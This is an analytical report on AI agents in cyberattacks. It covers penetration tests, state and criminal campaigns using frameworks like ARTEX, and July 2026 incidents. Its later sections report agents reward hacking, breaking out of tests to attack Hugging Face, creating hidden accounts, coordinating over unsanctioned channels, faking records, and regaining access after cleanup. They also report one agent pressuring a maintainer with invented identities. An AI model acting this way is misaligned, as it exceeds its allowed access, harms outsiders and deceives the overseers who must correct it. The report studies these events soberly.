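The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access, so AISI was testing what an insider, or someone who had hijacked an insider's account, could do. Working alone, it reached other users' data in five steps, through a weakness that AISI hadn't known about. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the weakness. One model found it for less than £150 in computing, and the whole exercise cost under £1,000, not counting staff time.

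AISI also asked models to review the platform's source code, which was easy to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many of these flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit in practice, and experienced engineers had to spend time working out which were real. An attacker has less need to do this, because an agent can try each one, though defenders may notice the attempts.

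Whether defenders notice an agent depends on their equipment. AISI's basic commercial alert system didn't flag any of the agent's activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of its aggressive behaviour as unusual. Small hospitals and water companies are more likely to have something like the basic system, if they have one at all. AISI doesn't report that anyone used the alerts to shut the agent out, so the exercise shows that good monitoring can detect an agent, but not that defenders would have stopped it in time.

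### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

The most realistic of these tests became public in October 2026, when the security start-up Cathedral said its agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outside researchers who find flaws in Anthropic's security. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, drew on a report in *The Washington Post*, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's findings. The agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software made by other companies.

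They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached users' conversations with Claude, or the company's source code or model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

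The 12 hours don't include the several days that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral's researchers had already spent failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The agents got in through a supplier instead. The supplier's flawed software had other corporate customers, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which supports the argument that agents could reach many organisations through a few suppliers. But Anthropic switched the software off until the supplier confirmed a repair, which suggests that this kind of access can disappear quickly after someone reports it.

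Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how much the intrusion matters. In its draft, Cathedral called the weaknesses "a wake-up call for every company in America" and said they revealed a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around the country's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum.

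Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to businesses, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the *Post*'s request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he said connecting outside software to company systems causes trouble for everyone.

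Stamos's view seems about right. A spy or an extortionist could do a lot with private messages and salary records, but Cathedral didn't reach Anthropic's models or any machinery. Neither Yildirim nor ifeng (凤凰网) reports how much Cathedral's staff steered the agents, so the intrusion is weaker evidence than AISI's exercise of what agents can do alone.

Anthropic also removed the intruder, which neither the university nor AISI is reported to have done. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), the company said its monitoring had detected "part" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked access the same day. It didn't say how much it had missed. Cathedral planned to report what it found, so it had little reason to hide or to fight to keep its access, as a criminal might.

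A claim about US government networks is much harder to assess. In June, The Next Web (2026) repeated an account that Claude Mythos had got into classified systems during an authorised test, "not in weeks, but in hours". It left open whether the account was accurate and noted that such a test shows speed rather than an actual breach.

### Staying in while defenders respond

The flaws in these live networks were not planted, so a common objection to simulations does not apply to the tests. The networks also included old servers, outside suppliers and real monitoring systems. The tests considerably strengthen the evidence that agents can gain access. They add much less evidence about persistence, because none of the agents had to keep its access for weeks against people trying to remove it.

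A short test can hardly measure persistence at all. Let *h* be the chance that defenders find and remove an intruder on any given day. If that chance stays the same, the probability that the intruder still has access after *n* days is:

(1 − *h*)ⁿ

If defenders have a 1% chance of removing an agent each day, the agent has a 99.5% chance of still having access after 12 hours. If the daily chance of removal is 5%, that probability is 97.5%, so a test like Cathedral's would almost never show a difference between the two agents. After 90 days, the probabilities are about 40% and 1%.

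*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an attacking agent on simulated networks with and without defenders. The agent achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals when nobody resisted, and between 0% and 55% when defending agents could secure machines and respond to the attack. In one military scenario, the attacker captured all 16 machines without defenders and none with them. In a company scenario, a defender only slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and reduced the number of machines it captured by 45%.

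Detecting the attacker didn't always stop it. In the company scenario, a smaller defending model noticed the intrusion ten times sooner than the larger one had. But it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

These results show that agents' high scores on undefended ranges can fall a long way when the ranges are defended, though the tests probably make defence look easier than it is. The defenders could lock down machines without interrupting any work, whereas a hospital can't casually disconnect a system its doctors are using. On one of the platforms, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues stopped each run after 60 minutes, so a defender who won there had held out for only an hour.

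An agent might not need to stay hidden if it can keep breaking back in. If it lasted an average of 20 days before defenders removed it, and took two days to return, it would have access about 91% of the time. Defenders would normally repair the flaw it had used, so it would need a new way in each time. Cathedral's agents found one way in in less than 12 hours, but nobody has published a test of whether agents can keep finding new ones as an organisation repairs the flaws they use.

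## Recorded attacks in which people used AI agents

Recorded attacks show what people want AI agents for, as well as what the agents can do, because attackers choose their own targets. The first recorded case is an espionage campaign in 2025, and the number of cases grows quickly from August 2026. Most of the known harm is stolen data and interrupted office services, and no agency has reported a death from any of these attacks.

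### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made a few decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from scouting a network to breaking into it.

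The hackers got into only a few of their targets. Claude sometimes invented results, reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. This slowed the hackers down because they had to check its findings before relying on them.

That checking could cancel much of the benefit. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can handle five to ten times as many targets, but only about three to five times as many if checking adds another 10% of the original labour. Newer models may need less checking, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy without human help.

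Anthropic could observe this campaign unusually well because the hackers' instructions and Claude's responses passed through its service. It couldn't see what the hackers did without Claude, so its figure for the AI's share of the work is an estimate.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells defences against such attacks, wrote in *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* that the campaign "completely changes the dynamics of cyberwarfare", although the same article describes the AI as following a script. The campaign showed that AI could save spies a great deal of labour. It is much weaker evidence that AI made them more successful, because they broke into so few of their roughly 30 targets.

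### Free tools and cheap models

By August 2026, attackers could run agents without relying on a company that might be monitoring them. Netzwoche's *Hacker greifen Regierung mit Team von KI-Agenten an* (2026) reports that the security company Dream that month described a suspected attack on Taiwanese government systems by hackers using open-source agents. Up to eight agents worked together at once and changed tactics when an approach failed. This was a far smaller group than the swarm in Amodei's warning.

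Investigators mention ARTEX more often than any other agentic offensive framework. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition kept spreading, according to the FBI's 13 November notice, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

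Estimates of how far ARTEX has spread vary widely. The FBI cited researchers who had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports a later count of 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the software. The larger figure includes panels seen at any time over nearly six months, which may explain much of the difference. Security researchers and authorised testers also run panels, so neither figure measures the number of attackers or victims.

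ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each user has to connect one. Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek, were the most common on the attackers' copies that investigators examined. This fits Anthropic's account of attackers switching to open models. It also means there may be no company that sees both sides of the exchange, as Anthropic did in 2025. Investigators now have to work out what happened mostly from traces in the victims' systems.

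### The autumn wave in Europe and Canada

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that organisations in several sectors had told the agency about incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. Some of the attacks interrupted online services, and others gave intruders a foothold from which agents could continue. The NCSC named no victims and published no count, so outsiders can't tell how large the rise was.

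Switzerland did publish numbers, and they changed with each report:

| Date | Attacks | Break-ins | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | No figure | All known cases | Companies and infrastructure operators in at least two sectors |
| 26 November | 5 | 4 | Three infrastructure operators, two of which the attackers entered, and other organisations |
| 2 December | 10 | 3 | Six cantonal (regional) authorities, one IT supplier, one educational institution, two financial companies |
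| 7 December | 12 | 3, plus a paid test | The same ten, a target in the postal sector and one the agency did not describe |

The first row comes from *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice from Switzerland's national cyber agency, the NCSC. Its director, Florian Schütz, gave the second set of figures in a broadcast interview, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agency later gave journalists the other two sets, which appear in Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) and Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026).

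These reports don't explain how four break-ins became three. The agency may have changed what it counted. The five cases in November included small and medium-sized companies that had come forward voluntarily, whereas Inside IT describes the twelve as attacks on critical infrastructure. If the later figures cover infrastructure alone, break-ins rose from two to three. Or one of the original four may have been the attack in the postal sector, which turned out to be the work of researchers in a programme that pays people for finding flaws.

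Some news reports made the cases sound worse than they were. The News International's *Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026) listed electricity, water and telecommunications providers among the affected sectors. According to The Hacker News, these sectors were only examples of what Switzerland counts as critical infrastructure. None of the eleven targets that the agency later described was an electricity or water company.

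The agency knew of no major disruption from the first five attacks. The clearest account of harm comes from the University of Lugano, which made its case public. In mid-November intruders took data on about 8,000 users, and the university's operations director, Alan Valnegri, considers identity theft the greatest danger. The university suspected an automated agent because its logs showed the intruder opening all the files at once. That is good evidence of automation, but a program without AI could do the same.

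It is unclear who carried out the Swiss attacks or how much humans directed the agents. The agency says such agents can choose their own tools and plan their next steps, but it has not said how closely anyone supervised them in these attacks.

Italy's national incident response team, CSIRT Italia, made a stronger claim that same week. According to The Hacker News, it said agents had broken into a large number of systems within a few hours, working in parallel without human input. This is some of the best official evidence for breadth, because the team observed the attacks itself. But "a large number of systems" could mean many computers at a few organisations or a few computers at many, and the first would be much less alarming for a country.

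On 21 November, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned organisations that attackers were increasingly using automated and AI-enabled tools against internet-connected systems (*Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks*, 2026). About ten days later, the Canadian government disclosed unauthorised activity on its own networks. The hackers appeared to be using AI-enabled tools, and the government might have to take some public web pages offline to repair flaws, according to The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026).

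An attack on the European Commission left staff unable to see their payslips, book leave or submit medical bills for ten days, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Cyberangriff auf die EU-Kommission*. The Commission confirmed a campaign against some of its systems, but by 19 November it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken personal data. Politico reported that the EU's response team had found evidence of ARTEX, though Januschewsky noted that no second independent source had yet supported this. He thinks people directed the attack and delegated the laborious parts to agents, which worries him more than an autonomous attack would because anyone could copy the method.

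### The American notices

The FBI's November notice lists ten affected industries, including energy, healthcare, defence and finance. In the attacks with the clearest harm, criminals took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI also reported that some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

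In one version of its notice, the FBI wrote that an attack through ConnectWise, a supplier of backup software, had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate areas in a cloud service. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced a version on 19 November that instead refers to "attempted sign-ins". That wording matches Microsoft's account, as relayed by The Hacker News, that agents run by a Chinese state-aligned group had tried to sign in to that many tenants and had entered some customers' systems. The 2,250 is therefore a count of attempts, and the group could have entered far fewer customers' systems.

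The security company CrowdStrike reported that in October another China-based group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malicious software at nine of them, less than 5% of the targets. The group may have entered others without planting anything, but even nine would be a good result for spies if they included a foreign ministry.

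The FBI thinks ARTEX lets people with very little expertise run complicated attacks on several targets at once. This is plausible, because RAND succeeded with an agent and simple instructions. However, the attackers whom Microsoft and CrowdStrike identified were groups linked to China, which probably had skilled staff already. According to The Hacker News, people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents in the campaigns documented so far. That is compatible with the FBI's description, in which ARTEX needs little human involvement once somebody has set a goal.

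On 1 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) circulated an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), in which it said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The alert doesn't distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones or describe the harm. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

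The FBI widened its warning on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), adding law enforcement to the list of targets. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's name for all AI.) The bureau drew on its investigations and on reports from victims and others. It dated these campaigns to "at least October". In November it had dated malicious use of ARTEX to August, but the new notice covers other frameworks too, so the later date doesn't mean that the FBI withdrew the earlier one. Skinner (2026) pointed out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

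### Familiar weaknesses and ordinary crime

None of the agencies describes a new kind of attack. The UK's NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. CISA said that the frameworks don't change attackers' methods or the flaws they look for. Schütz, the Swiss director, said that agents "cannot get into a system" that has no flaw (Constantin, 2026, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*).

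These findings are reassuring about well-kept networks, but many hospitals, councils and small utilities don't have them. An organisation could once leave a minor weakness unrepaired for years because no attacker had time to look for it. The NCSC says an agent can find a forgotten access key in minutes. Old weaknesses therefore become more dangerous, and more organisations are exposed, even if agents never discover anything new.

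The autumn attacks also used less of AI's ability than laboratory tests might suggest. The agents in the NCSC's cases used flaws that defenders already understood, although Astra can find unknown ones in hardened software. Attackers have little reason to pay for a better model if a cheap one gets them in. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026), in the Financial Times, quotes the British hacker turned researcher Marcus Hutchins making a similar point, that "most attackers don't get points for style". Hutchins thinks hackers mainly use AI to trick people into handing over their passwords. He suspects that the most capable states are saving their best discoveries, so their recorded attacks may understate what they can do.

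The best evidence that cybercrime hasn't changed in kind comes from Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group Orange. Its researchers track cyber extortion, in which hackers steal data to sell or hold for ransom. They counted about 7,500 cases in the first nine months of 2026, Wilson reported. Some of the hackers may have used AI tools, but according to Orange's research, AI did not run any of the attacks. Charl van der Walt, who leads the research, said AI "is not driving the security problem" but revealing problems that already existed.

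Extortion was already growing quickly. Orange counted roughly 1,500 cases in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average increase of about 36% a year. The monthly rate for 2026 was about 41% above that of 2025, only slightly faster than the earlier average. If agents had already transformed this kind of crime, the increase would probably have been much larger.

Orange's count ended in September, when the NCSC says AI-assisted attacks began to rise, so it mostly covers the period before ARTEX spread. It also includes only extortion, which leaves out spies who try to go undetected. An extortionist has to contact the victim, but the demand for money doesn't show how they got in, so Orange may have missed some agents. Still, the conclusion that people ran most of the attacks would be wrong only if Orange had missed a great many.

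### Breaking in and staying in

The autumn cases provide strong evidence of access and some evidence of breadth. They provide much weaker evidence of persistence, because no agency has published a case in which AI agents carried out a sustained operation.

In some cases, attackers took the first steps towards keeping their access. The FBI recorded intruders creating accounts and installing remote-control software, which people do when they intend to come back. The nine organisations CrowdStrike reported on had malicious software on their systems, and the NCSC also described footholds. These findings don't show how long the access lasted, or whether the attackers kept it after the defenders noticed.

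Other cases show only how quickly an attacker can gain privileged access, as in the three-hour intrusions, or how many attempts agents can make, as in the 2,250 attempted sign-ins. In the Italian cases, many systems were taken over in a few hours, but that doesn't show that an attacker could hold them for a month. At Lugano, the intruder could take everything of value in one intrusion and had no need to keep access.

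The European Commission's ten-day interruption shows how long some services were unavailable, not how long the attackers had access. An organisation may keep a system offline for days after removing an intruder, to look for damage and make repairs. The case is therefore better evidence about recovery than about persistence. A ten-day outage is inconvenient if it affects payslips, but would be serious if it left a hospital without patient records.

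One reason for the gap is that these frameworks generate a lot of noticeable activity. Attackers who use them trade stealth for speed, according to *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026). The NCSC thinks the activity is easy to detect for now, but warns that this could change if developers make stealth a priority. In some of the cases the FBI described, security software blocked the intruders when they tried to reach the servers that control accounts across a whole network. GPT-6 Astra also scored hardly better than its predecessor at evasion in Irregular's tests.

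The FBI warns that an attack may set off alerts and still reach its goal before staff can coordinate a response. It wants organisations to isolate compromised systems automatically and let people review the decision afterwards, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. That should give intruders less time inside a system, unless the automatic defender locks itself out, as one did in the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

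The choice of models may also explain why attackers have shown more speed than endurance. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged further behind closed models on long attacks than on short tasks. If ARTEX users mostly choose such models for their price, the attacks recorded in autumn understate what the best agents could do. Attackers could get better results just by connecting a stronger model to the same software.

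The record is also too recent to settle the matter. ARTEX appeared in July, and the FBI traces its misuse to August, so by early December no ARTEX intrusion could have lasted much more than four months. Investigators often need time to find an intruder and more time to publish their findings. An operation that began in September and is still undetected would not be in the record yet.

Agents may not need to be good at staying inside networks. An attacker can use them to break into many networks quickly, then hand the few most valuable ones to experienced people. A human team could manage CrowdStrike's nine organisations out of more than 200, for example. This approach suits espionage, because a spy agency can concentrate on a handful of ministries. It suits a country-wide attack less well, because the attacker would have to hold hundreds of networks at once and would soon run out of experienced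 people. Agents that could hold networks on their own would remove that limit, so evidence that they can stay in many networks for weeks would matter much more than another speed record.

### Why the counts could be too high or too low

Investigators can overstate AI's role in an attack because the evidence is ambiguous. Speed and simultaneous activity suggest automation, but hackers automated their work long before AI agents existed. Security companies and victims can also have reasons to exaggerate. The companies gain customers when an attack sounds new, and a victim may find it less embarrassing to blame an advanced AI than a weak password.

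The public makes the same mistake with events that weren't attacks. In November, failures hit Microsoft email in 70 countries, US air traffic and an internal network at the National Security Agency, and many people suspected coordinated cyberterrorism. According to Wilson, US officials blamed a rush to update software. AI contributed indirectly, because it now helps defenders find flaws faster than organisations can safely fix them. At the time, these hurried updates had disrupted daily life more widely than any attack by agents that the FBI, CISA or their European counterparts had described.

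Success rates are especially unreliable because an organisation is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. After the first Swiss notice, Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) reported a "100%" success rate in its headline. Suppose agents attack 1,000 organisations and get into 50, a true success rate of 5%. If 60% of the victims report the break-in and 1% of the others report the failed attempt, the agency receives about 40 reports, of which 30 describe successes. The apparent success rate is about 76%.

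If, after a public warning, 7% of the organisations that repelled an attack reported it, the agency would receive about 97 reports, including the same 30 successful attacks, and the apparent success rate would drop to 31%. These figures are invented, but they roughly match the Swiss change from four in five to three in ten, so that change doesn't show that the agents became less effective or that the defences improved. The Swiss agency also found that the number of freely accessible agents had almost doubled since October, but this is a similarly weak measure of danger because it counts available tools rather than attacks.

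Other biases keep attacks out of the record. Many organisations never discover an intrusion, and those without good logs may not be able to tell whether an agent carried it out. The Swiss agency keeps reports confidential unless publication would help protect others or the victim agrees. Because agencies hear mainly about attacks that somebody noticed, easily detected frameworks are probably overrepresented, and a stealthy agent run by a capable state could be missing altogether.

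These biases affect the estimates of access and persistence differently. Even without an accurate success rate, the many confirmed cases show that agents can break into real organisations. The lack of reports of sustained operations is harder to interpret. Agents may not yet be able to keep their access for long, or the best of them may have avoided detection since the summer. The noise, the blocked moves and Irregular's flat evasion scores make the first explanation more likely for the tools that criminals are using now. They are much weaker evidence of what a well-funded intelligence service could do with a better model.

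## Attacks that agents carried out without being asked

People chose the targets in the campaigns described so far. But in July 2026, agents attacked outsiders during tests at OpenAI and AISI without being told to. These incidents show that hundreds of agents can coordinate an intrusion. They provide much less evidence about whether agents could continue once people were trying to stop them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

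The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation on its own task. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, went beyond their intended limits and began exchanging messages. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

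METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions. About 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

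The agents did not need to attack Hugging Face, even to cheat. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, and they could have got full marks by submitting those answers. But they wrongly inferred that the scoring system would check how they had got them. METR thinks they attacked mainly for clues about the scoring, while OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions.

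The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code, along with some internal data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but it never reached a product. They also used four accounts on other online services. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that OpenAI counted roughly 17,600 hostile actions.

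### Missed warnings and a partly accidental end

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave one another messages, and an OpenAI team sees some of this and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a hacking test, but the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and staff find that agents had taken control of it |
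| 6–7 July | OpenAI replaces the service, which erases the agents' messages, and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents start exchanging messages again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment, including the eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Because so many had already stopped, we can't infer from the incident how long Hugging Face would have needed to remove the whole group.

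OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests a week after the attack ended. It then stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its systems, and halted all use of the research model by 25 July.

### Incidents at AISI, Anthropic and elsewhere

AISI had a smaller incident the same month, while comparing two cyber ranges. It ran seven models 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to other settings, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used.

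In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI concedes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, because the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

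AISI had given these agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Faulty instructions led some of them to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution, but others overstepped even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents treated the people they were deceiving as real or as part of a fictional test.

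Anthropic has reported that agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, but it counts any clear violation of what developers or users intended, a much broader category than attacks on outsiders. Because the incidents involve so many developers, the problem is hard to attribute to one careless laboratory.

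### Warning or negligence?

Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as a preview of what a more capable swarm could do. The case for this reading is that the agents had no hostile goal and no human leader, but still took over parts of a technology company's infrastructure for the sake of a test score. Models have also improved a great deal since, and both Astra models solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to solve. If agents that strong had the same tendencies, they could probably do more damage. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

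Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blames the people who ran the test. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," he said in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), and he called the test's security "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, attributed the attack to negligence rather than a super-capable AI. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), he takes the incidents seriously but objects to people using them as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments" when they should be securing their systems.

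OpenAI's own account supports much of this criticism. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and that both became more common as training went on. It had also trained its models to collaborate, and some learned to do so through channels that nobody had provided. It ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, and restarted them two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service. In later experiments, the research team found that OpenAI's normal product set-up could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the same test.

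That reduction is large, but some agents could still overstep in ordinary use. If, for example, normal safeguards cut the share of agents that overstep from 1% under test conditions to 0.01%, a million agents working on equally frustrating tasks would still produce about 100 incidents. Most customers don't set agents impossible hacking tasks, so the real number should be far lower. But OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary, and they don't cover laboratories that keep running tests with reduced safeguards.

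Misra and Amodei disagree more about what the attack implies than about what happened. If the agents did what their training had rewarded, there is no need to suppose that they were pursuing their own agenda. But OpenAI didn't intend to reward this behaviour and discovered how far it had gone only after the attack. A model that does what it was trained to do is still dangerous if its developer doesn't know what that is. The sceptics are right that better security would probably have prevented this attack, but their argument is less reassuring about the next one, because it relies on every developer testing more carefully than OpenAI and AISI did.

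### Coordination and scale

METR's evidence makes it much harder to doubt, as one reasonably could before July, that hundreds of agents can work together without a person in charge. One agent became an organiser and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Others specialised in parts of the attack or recruited helpers, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test. METR thinks the group reached goals that no single agent of similar ability could have reached.

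The agents also wasted effort by duplicating work and coming into conflict, and in the period METR studied they never found a general way to fool the scoring system. The records were too long for three people to read, so METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for most of them. METR warns that the model tended to adopt the agents' point of view and may have made their teamwork look more impressive than it was. METR also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately deceived it, since agents running on the same model had joined the attack.

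Conditions also made teamwork unusually easy. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and many were stuck on the same kind of problem. They concentrated on one company, so when one agent found a way in, hundreds of others could use it. Agents attacking hundreds of different organisations would get less from each discovery, unless their victims all relied on the same software. The incident is therefore evidence about how many agents can join an attack, but only weak evidence about how many victims they could attack at once.

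### Lasting control and intent

The agents did show a crude form of persistence. OpenAI erased their messages on 6 July, but new agents set up another way to communicate within about a day of the tests restarting. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems by using material that earlier agents had left behind. This supports RAND's suggestion that an incomplete clean-up helps later agents.

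But OpenAI was unknowingly helping the agents by starting new ones and paying for their computing. A swarm outside its developer's control would have to find its own computing. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents assumed the lockout was a technical fault and waited for the service to come back instead of fighting to stay in.

Specialists disagree about whether a model could survive outside its developer's control. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, has said that people could not unplug such a model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees "a zero chance" of this for Anthropic's most capable models, because they need machines that are "functionally supercomputers", which are found almost only in data centres. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute,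 a non-profit focused on the risks of new technologies, thinks an agent could rent that hardware from a cloud company that doesn't know what it is hosting.

Tait's argument makes it very unlikely that a leading model could hide on hijacked cameras and home routers, but it doesn't rule out hiding on rented machines. The owner of a rented machine can switch it off, though, so the agent would have to either keep paying and avoid suspicion or keep moving. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could end their runs as soon as it understood what they were doing. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly calls Amodei's forecast "not a credible warning" because it doesn't explain how a botnet would last or escape the police.

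Nothing in the July incidents suggests that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. The OpenAI agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because it might help the group cheat. METR didn't investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It found faked entries in at least 96 of the agents' records, although the agents seem to have meant them for the automated scorer, not for people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts at faking it observed affected the logs it uses for monitoring.

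Agents can cause harm without intending to. The outage at OpenAI on 4 July was a side effect of agents sending too much traffic to one service. A similar side effect on a hospital's network could delay treatment, but the agents in these incidents didn't reach a hospital or any industrial equipment, so we can only guess how they would behave there.

### AI as a threat actor

On 8 December 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that AI itself was becoming a new kind of attacker, in addition to the states, criminals and individuals that security agencies usually distinguish. EconoTimes' *Uncontrolled AI Cyberattacks Pose Threat to U.S. Security, Analysts Warn* summarises the commentary, by Maria Dooling, Ben Hayum and Paul Scharre. They cite the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, along with reported losses of control at the Chinese companies Alibaba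 and Moonshot, and think a serious threat could be months rather than years away.

Dooling and colleagues describe several ways uncontrolled AI could emerge. A company could lose control of a model before releasing it, thieves could leak one, or a model could copy itself wherever it found enough computing power. People who run open-weight models can remove the safeguards and any means of shutting them down. Governments could also lose control of AI they had trained for long, secret hacking operations. Such AI would already have practice at avoiding detection.

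Some of their evidence doesn't fit. They mention a faulty AI-written intelligence report that nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. Boarding it could have caused a dangerous confrontation, but the report was an error that people almost acted on, not an attack by AI. The July incidents also don't support the forecast of months, since people regained control within days or weeks in each case.

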